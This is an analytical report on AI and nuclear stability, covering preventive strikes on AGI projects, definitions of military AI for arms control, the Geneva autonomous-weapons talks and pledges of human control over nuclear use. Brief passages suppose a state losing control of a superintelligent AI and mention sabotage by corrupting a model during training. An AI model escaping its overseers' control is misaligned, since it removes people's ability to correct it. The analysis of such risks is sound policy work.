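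If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale argues that AI could cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 for the leading state while its rival still paid $1 million a missile. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States abandoned this 1980s idea because of its cost but has revived it in its Golden Dome programme.

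A rival would still have ways around the shield. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Fearon thinks such options rule out a perfect defence. He is probably right, but that might not reassure a rival much, because it would have to build and maintain new weapons just to keep the deterrent it already had, and it would be vulnerable if the shield was ready before those weapons were.

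### A lead in advanced AI

A large lead in AI itself could be more frightening than tracking systems or interceptors, because their purposes are known and nobody knows what the lead would produce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them. Some analysts think that the first state to control such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals without fear of unacceptable retaliation. A rival that believed this might launch a preventive strike before the system was finished.

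*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. It describes an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which then design their own successors. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The leading state might then find a way to locate submarines, build a working missile shield or invent a weapon nobody has foreseen. If instead it lost control of its AI, every other state would be in danger too. A rival would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not it expected the leader to stay in control.

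Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will sabotage any project that looks likely to give one state dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep these steps from turning into a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the sequence clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

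The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of small preventive attacks to avoid a worse outcome.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat would be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer the first objection, since they expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary. The second is harder to answer, because a saboteur also has to know which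 project to attack and when.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) offers a model that helps separate the disagreements. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival has to guess whether that state will use it for domination. If the rival would lose *c* by fighting a preventive war and *V* by being dominated, it attacks when the probability of domination is greater than *c*/*V*. The same rule applies to pre-emption, with an imminent strike in place of future domination.

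In reality the rival would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the leader was on course to get one. Suppose it saw a 50 per cent chance that the advantage was possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leader was on course to get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would then use it. The probability of domination would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. If the rival counted domination as a loss of 100, war with a nuclear power might be a loss of 95, and the rival would need to be 95 per cent sure of domination before war became the better choice. Covert sabotage with a loss of only 10 would be worth trying, because the expected loss from domination is about 13, provided that the sabotage worked and did not lead to war. On these invented figures sabotage is much more likely than open war, and the risk of escalation depends a good deal on how the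 victim responds.

Sceptics mostly dispute that a decisive advantage is possible. Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack, so even a huge economic lead would give limited power over a nuclear-armed state. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea cannot make North Korea give up what it cares about most, even though their combined economies are about a thousand times the size of its own. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and that this might not always work.

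These arguments are convincing if rivals have time to adapt. They are weaker if AI improves from human level to far beyond it within months, and Lalwani accepts that such rapid progress could change the assessment. Winter-Levy compares how quickly an AI lead becomes a military advantage with how quickly a threatened state can protect its forces. If the advantage comes first, the threatened state will be exposed for a time. Winter-Levy expects testing, bureaucracy and leaders' caution to delay the advantage even if AI improves that quickly.

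Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think preventive war is unlikely overall, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state that already had AGI might expect to win with fewer losses, whereas a state that was behind would be attacking a stronger rival based on a forecast.

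Analysts are already discussing such attacks. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the CNAS report suggests military strikes. Recommending an exercise is much milder than planning to bomb data centres, but officials in Beijing who read the OECD entry would have another reason to raise their *q*.

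Tracking systems and missile defences threaten a rival mainly once armed forces have them, so a limit on fielding them addresses much of the rival's fear. Limits on deployment are less suited to preventing an attack on an AI project, because the attack would come while engineers were still building the system. A promise about how the finished system would be used could prevent the attack only if the rival believed it beforehand. Proposals to reassure rivals about advanced AI aim to make such promises believable.

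### Real and perceived vulnerability

Leaders act on what they believe about *c*₁, *c*₂ and *q*, and they can overestimate either their own vulnerability or their rival's. A state may fear for submarines that nobody can find. It may also trust a tracking system that has missed several of its rival's submarines, and so believe that its *c*₁ is 40 when it is still 95. Sceptics such as Fearon have strong evidence that real vulnerability is limited, but a leader who has not accepted that evidence may still strike. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage, but argues that states' belief that it would is enough to give them a reason for preventive war.

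Governments may also misjudge who has a capability. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated a private company's achievement as part of American state power. An American company could therefore frighten China with a model that the Pentagon had no plans to use.

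The kind of technology affects how such mistakes arise. A rival can see missile-defence sites and satellite launches, so it has time to respond, though it may also start to worry years before the system works. Software that extracts more information from existing satellite images leaves no visible trace, so a state might not know that its launchers had become easy to find. A rival without such software would also struggle to prove that it had none.

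Telling leaders more about AI might not reduce the risk of a first strike. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma raised by RAND's research on preventive attack. Leaders who believe in very powerful AI are more likely to consider attacking, so briefing them on the technology could increase the danger, but keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness would help reduce the uncertainty without speeding up the race, although a state that showed how far ahead it was could confirm its rival's worst fears.

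A state that feels vulnerable will probably try to protect its forces long before it considers a first strike, but some protective measures are dangerous. Driving mobile launchers faster, for example, causes more accidents. A government that fears for its command network may also give junior officers the authority to launch. Giving junior officers this authority, like adopting a policy of launching on warning, makes retaliation more certain but also makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. This is true even if the AI that prompted the change could never have disabled the network.

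## Defining the systems to be restrained

Before states can limit AI that might lead to a strike, they have to agree on which systems the limit covers. A system that could start a strike by mistake may have little in common with one that could frighten a rival into striking first, so a definition written for one may not cover the other. Negotiators could define the systems by function (what a system does by itself), by place (whether it is inside the nuclear command network, NC3), by capability (what it could do) or by effect (what it does to a rival's second-strike capability).

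### Four definitions and five systems

A fair comparison needs rules that someone could apply. Suppose that a limit would cover:

- by function, any AI that attacks a target without a person approving the attack;
- by place, any AI inside NC3, in the broad American sense of the term;
- by capability, any AI that could launch a nuclear weapon, or could find, disable or destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or command network, whatever its owner uses it for;
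- by effect, any AI whose deployment would seriously weaken a rival's ability to retaliate.

The table shows which of five hypothetical systems each rule would cover. The cyber agent is a program that can break into computer networks with little human help.

| System | Function | Place | Capability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nuclear launcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that estimates the chance of imminent attack | No | Only if it runs inside NC3 | No | No |
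| Submarine-tracking software | No | No | Yes | Only if it can find most of a rival's submarines |
| Cyber agent able to enter military networks | Only if nobody has to approve its attacks | No | Probably | Only if it can block or delay retaliation |
| Self-firing missile interceptor | Yes | No | Only if it can hit nuclear missiles | Only in large numbers |

None of the definitions covers all five systems. The forecasting model is the hardest to cover because only a definition by place covers it, and only if the model runs inside NC3.

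A definition by function covers the machine that people fear most, one that launches missiles by itself. It would not have covered VRYAN, the Soviet forecasting program, because VRYAN did not launch weapons, and it might not have covered Perimeter if a junior officer made the final decision to launch. It does cover an interceptor that defends a warship when the crew has no time to approve each shot, although such a weapon does not threaten any country's nuclear deterrent.

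Defining the systems as those that belong to nuclear command has the advantage that a military already knows which ones they are. But this definition covers a program that schedules radar repairs, and it misses any system outside nuclear command that a state could use against a rival's forces. A government could also evade it by moving a model to another agency. The KGB ran VRYAN as an intelligence program, so a rule about military command systems might never have applied to it.

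A definition by capability is harder to evade, because moving or relabelling a system does not change what it can do. But it is too broad. An agent that can enter a military network can probably enter a bank's, and a security company might use the same agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks. As general-purpose models improve, the definition would cover more and more models that nobody built for war. It would still exclude the forecasting model, which cannot find or launch weapons.

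A definition by effect comes closest to what a rival fears, but it leaves out the automatic launcher, because a machine that fires a state's own missiles does not change how easily either side can find the other's forces. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the rival. Software that can follow two submarines at a time matters little to a state with ten at sea but could be disastrous for a state with two. To apply the definition, the two states would have to discuss how well their submarines hide, which neither wants to reveal. The effect also depends on how people use a system. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. The same drones could have attacked a fuel depot without affecting Russia's nuclear forces.

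Negotiators could use different definitions for different dangers. They could define systems by function and place of use when limiting automated launch or faulty warning, and by capability and effect when limiting systems that threaten a rival's forces.

States could also restrict conduct instead of systems. Su and colleagues expect states to resist blanket bans on capabilities that might give them an advantage, and suggest rules of behaviour inspired by the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They give two examples of activities such rules might address. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI that processed sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In May 2024 a Chinese radar satellite, which probably carried AI processors, took images of the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. A rule against trailing missile submarines would apply whether or not AI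 was involved, so states would not have to define AI.

### Dual uses and software updates

Any of these boundaries is hard to apply to software, because the same code can serve pre-emption or retaliation. A program that assigns missiles to targets does the same calculation whether or not the enemy has already fired. If Soviet engineers had connected Perimeter to early-warning satellites instead of explosion sensors, the same launch equipment could have fired before any warhead landed. An inspector who read only the launch code would not have seen the difference.

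A definition can distinguish systems by what triggers them. For instance, it could treat a launcher that responds to a missile warning differently from one that responds to explosions. That would not work for tracking software, which has no trigger. Once the software has located a submarine, a navy can sink it before or during a war, or leave it alone.

Weapons that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead create a similar problem. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, but warn that it might have to apply to every platform able to carry both kinds of weapon. Otherwise a state could keep its system by calling it conventional. The wider ban would prevent this but would bring many conventional weapons into a nuclear agreement, which would make armed forces less willing to accept it.

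A software update can also move a system across the boundary. An interceptor that waits for an operator's approval may need only a changed setting to fire by itself. With tracking software, the change can be less obvious. Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea and the software has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If an update raises the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, the probability of finding all four rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which leaves the rival much more vulnerable even though the ships and sensors haven't changed.

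The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation.

The word "significantly" causes difficulty. The group's chair said on 3 September 2026 that he had adopted "material" because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is not much clearer to an engineer who has to decide whether an improvement from 50 to 90 per cent needs a review. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but the state would have to retest the system after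 every update, and its rival would have to believe the results.

### Advice that settles a decision

A definition by function assumes that it is possible to tell whether a person or a machine made a decision. But a machine's advice that practically determines the decision of a president with six minutes and one recommended option would influence a president with a day and several advisers much less.

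The software is identical in both cases, so a definition that covers advice would also have to specify how the software is used. For example, it could cover any model whose recommendation reaches a leader without the underlying data or a second assessment from people who have not seen the model's answer.

Some nuclear powers have promised human control over actions critical to "informing" and executing a decision on nuclear use, and this promise could cover such advice. Su and colleagues point out that governments have not fully explained which actions they mean. A broad reading might include a weather forecast, and a narrow one might include only the president's final briefing. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS instead asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". That is sensible guidance for training, but it doesn't specify how heavily people must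 rely on a system before it should be restricted.

### Whose NC3?

Defining the systems by where they are used is also difficult because states disagree about what counts as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to software and applications in technical command-and-control systems. The American term covers the whole chain from warning to launch. A promise to keep a certain kind of AI out of NC3 could therefore apply to a model that interprets radar data in the United States but not to a similar model in China. Each government could keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of cheating.

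Negotiators could avoid the term and list the tasks they want to cover, such as detecting missiles, recommending targets and sending launch orders. The list would have to be specific, since states organise these tasks differently and keep many details secret. Nobody seems to be drafting such a list. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

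### Human control or human judgment

A limit could instead cover any system that lacks human control. All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have endorsed some version of the principle of human control, as have India and Pakistan, but governments have spent years arguing about what it means, mostly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Many states in those talks want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that this implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Other states think the law requires different degrees of human involvement in different circumstances. For example, a weapon that attacks ships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean might need less supervision than one used in a city.

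In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia also opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and the words "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". At a September 2026 meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes.

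The United States prefers to describe the human role in terms of judgment. A Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons aims to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials also find "human in the loop" misleading for conventional weapons, because it suggests that a person steers the weapon continuously from launch to impact. Su and colleagues note that such control is nearly impossible in practice.

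Russia is right that "meaningful" is vague, but its own position would let a state call almost any arrangement human control. "Appropriate" is vague too. The American argument about impact is reasonable for a missile that has to find its target after launch, but it has little bearing on the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, because people can control that decision without steering the missile. The United States sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones, so it could prefer "judgment" in one set of talks and still accept "control" in another.

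The chair of the expert group proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states accepted the phrase in 2025, but they disagreed about its legal status. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan considered such control an implicit requirement of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how states fight wars. The United States considered it useful guidance on how to comply with that law, and a state can ignore guidance without breaking a rule.

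Some governments object to requiring human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States led a political declaration on military AI and considered including a sentence on such control. Officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned the sentence, and it was left out. Su and colleagues write that these officials privately worried that requiring a human decision to use nuclear weapons might make such a decision seem legitimate.

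### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest attempt to define a class of military AI has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that states consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its members began discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2014. An expert group has led the work since 2017, and its decisions require consensus.

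Much of the argument was about single words. In September 2025 the draft described such a weapon as one that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "identify", fearing that the description would otherwise include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word could make the definition too narrow. By December the chair had put "identify" back.

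States also argued about whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most wanted to delete it, since a weapon that only injures people or destroys objects raises many of the same problems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. The December draft from the GGE on LAWS kept the word, but a weapon still meets the draft's definition even if it can be used without killing anyone or a human operator sets the parameters for its targets.

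When the United Nations' expert group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, its draft definition covered weapons, together with the technology built into how they work, that could identify a target, select it and attack it with no operator stepping in. A transcript from that day in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows South Africa proposing to change "identify" to "positively identify" to make the description more certain. The change could have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that fired at objects without positively identifying them might have fallen outside the definition.

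Shortly before the group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the description. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to all of it, and neither a weapon's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them. An interceptor that can fire by itself would therefore count even if its crew normally approves each shot, and a state could not exempt it by calling it defensive. This is a sensible answer to the problem of dual uses, though the definition covers only the ability to attack without a person.

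The agreed text, which is not binding, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening it. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Russia had opposed all four words in 2024. They were vague, but engineers could try to test the qualities they referred to.

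The chair had already removed a paragraph about manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. The removal of the paragraph is a serious loss for anyone who wants to restrain deployment as well as use.

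The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft's definition workable. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships. These proposals would protect civilians, but the second would do nothing for crisis stability because it would permit attacks on missile launchers and early-warning radars.

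Of the five systems in the table, only the interceptor clearly fits the description. The forecasting model and the tracking software do not attack anything by themselves, and it is debatable whether a cyber agent is a weapon. Even the automatic nuclear launcher may fall outside the description, partly because the convention concerns conventional weapons. The chair also said that a system remains within the description when it selects from a category of targets, but he did not say the same for cases where people have already chosen a specific group of targets. A launcher like Perimeter would fire at targets that planners had picked long before, and the machine would determine only when to attack. Diplomats wrote the definition to protect civilians from weapons that select their own targets, so it is a poor model for an agreement on nuclear launch, where timing matters most.

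Some states agreed to the text but read it narrowly. Türkiye said the references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It added that nothing in the report obliged states to share source code or training data. Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes but called the result a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the convention.

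By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines. The convention's members had to decide the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement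 was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. The group can still recommend a binding protocol, but any of the convention's 128 members can block it.

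## Keeping the decision to strike in human hands

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the rule that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No other limit on military AI has as much support among them. But each government has worded the rule differently, and the wording determines whether it covers only the order to launch or also the warnings and advice that lead someone to give it.

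### What governments have promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then suggested to colleagues at the White House that the United States officially promise this. In *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, he recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, almost because those officials had bigger concerns.

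In a joint paper for the NPT review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. "Informing" covers the sensing, assessment and advice that precede a decision, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and launching. However, each government can choose which actions count as "critical". The US nuclear posture review, published two months later, promised a human in the loop for the same kinds of action and applied this to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so an order to stop firing would also need a person.

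China took longer to make any such promise. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western declarations. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence is much narrower than the 2022 text. Either country could let a model interpret the radar data, estimate the chance of an attack, draw up the president's options and later route the launch order without breaking its word. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call the statement an agreement, but he counted it as a success because Chinese and American accounts of a meeting rarely contain the same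 sentence about nuclear weapons.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use. That principle applies after the president has decided, and it doesn't restrict the advice the president receives beforehand. Congress also worded the provision as a statement of policy ("should not") rather than a prohibition.

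Several governments issued their own statements in 2025 and 2026, which the Arms Control Association has collected. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to be under human control. Responsibility is weaker than control, since a commander can be responsible for something a machine did without human approval. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use them, and has endorsed a 2024 document from a South Korean summit on military AI that repeats the Western phrase about "informing and executing".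 The association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

The Trump administration reaffirmed the American promise in May 2026 but changed the wording. The new version commits the United States to retaining a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The change could strengthen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken it, because a single analyst anywhere in the warning system would be enough to put a human in the loop for "informing".

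| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French paper, 2022 | Covered where "critical" | Assumed to be human | Covered where "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Not covered by the principle of human action | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
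| Indian statements, 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Covered | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |

None of these texts would clearly have ruled out Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching after the leadership's death, so long as an officer in the bunker made the final decision. The American texts come closest to ruling it out, because they refer to decisions by the president.

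### The understanding in Shenzhen

The newest and broadest commitment came from President Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

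Unlike the Biden–Xi statement, this would apply to conventional and cyber operations. A state could not, for example, let an AI system decide to bomb a rival's missile launchers. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because it would cover a technician who only switched the system on hours before it acted.

It is also unclear what the Chinese side accepted. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That aim is broader and vaguer than the agreement Bessent described, and it does not mention military operations. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has publicly explained how that agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.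 The two governments would also still have to decide which operations are "major".

The 2024 statement looks firmer than the outcome of the Shenzhen talks. It covers less, but both governments published it in the same words, whereas Bessent and Xinhua described the talks differently.

### Resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. Mexico began consultations on a draft in July 2025, and on 1 December the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It urges nuclear powers that have not done so to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice,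 and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums how they are doing this, voluntarily and without harming national security.

The resolution doesn't bind anyone or ban AI from command networks. Mexico's delegate pointed out that it created no new process and cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record of the Assembly's disarmament committee. Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

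The three Western powers gave a single reason in France's joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), objecting that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise. Their objection has some merit. The preamble mentions AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but it leaves out early warning, where Vaddi thinks faster detection could give a president more time to think. Japan and Switzerland, which have no nuclear arsenals to protect, made the same complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but regretted that the text had not shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

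Still, a missing paragraph about benefits is a weak reason for the three governments to reject a demand they say they already meet. The request to publish and "operationalise" a policy probably mattered more. Under their own promise, they decide which actions are critical and need not tell anyone what they decided. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, read the votes similarly, arguing that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations and that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent this. The United States was more open about its motives when it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

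Russia's objections were broader. Its delegate argued that nuclear AI should not be separated from the wider subject of strategic stability, that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it, and that the resolution was premature because nobody had agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Those definitions are indeed disputed, but a few months later Russia assured the NPT conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own forces, a claim that is just as hard to interpret without a definition.

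Pakistan had a better argument. According to Mennesson and Harjani, it complained that the resolution ignored dangers outside the command network. Submarine-tracking software would be one such danger. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. On 19 October, India told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). States had already met in Geneva for three days in June to discuss military AI more broadly. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*,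 calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. It took place under the companion resolution, which the United States and Russia had opposed. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) notes that none of the nuclear powers attended the conference.

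### When a person's approval counts for something

Even if every nuclear power keeps the rule that a person must approve each launch, that approval guards against a machine's mistake only if the person would sometimes refuse. Whether they would depends on how much time and independent information they have, how their superiors have trained them, and what effect a refusal would have.

AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to strike. Vaddi expects it to combine warning data faster than people can, and points out that even a few minutes matter to a president. Mennesson and Harjani fear that its rapid output will instead leave less time to respond, deliberate and pursue diplomacy. Both could be right, depending on how a military uses the time saved. The president gains time if software speeds up the assessment and the deadline stays the same, but not if planners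 use the faster assessment to justify a faster launch. In that case, the president would also have a less familiar system to question.

Independent information matters because of how evidence combines. Imagine that officers put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before any alarm. Their warning model detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

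(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

If a second source has the same error rates, makes its errors independently and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 0.91. If the second source is instead an officer who looks at the model's output and always agrees with it, the chance is still 0.09. But a president told that the warning system and an experienced officer both report an attack could easily assume the chance is 0.91, in which case having a human in the loop has made the warning more persuasive without making it more reliable.

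To avoid this, at least some sensor data would have to reach the officer without passing through the model, and the officer would have to record a judgement before seeing the model's answer. Both steps take time, so a government that wants an answer in three minutes may be unable to keep a promise of human control over "informing" a decision.

Training is the condition that experiments can best inform, and their results complicate the case for it. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with help from either a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among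 those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

If the same pattern holds among officers, a short introductory course could do harm by moving them from mild distrust to too much trust. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so they did not measure the effect of training. Their participants were also ordinary adults, who did not face the pressure of knowing that a wrong answer could start or lose a nuclear war. Mennesson and Harjani expect that pressure to make people more likely to trust a model too much, because its recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's.

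A military could learn more about how its officers respond to false warnings by planting some in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Records of ordinary duty would not show this, because an officer's approval of 200 correct assessments does not indicate what he would do with a wrong one.

An officer's freedom to refuse depends partly on what the system does if nobody answers. If it waits for approval, it does nothing while the officer hesitates, but if it goes ahead unless somebody objects, hesitating has the same effect as approving. That freedom also depends on incentives, because an officer who expects to be punished for dismissing a real attack but not for passing on a false alarm will pass on nearly everything.

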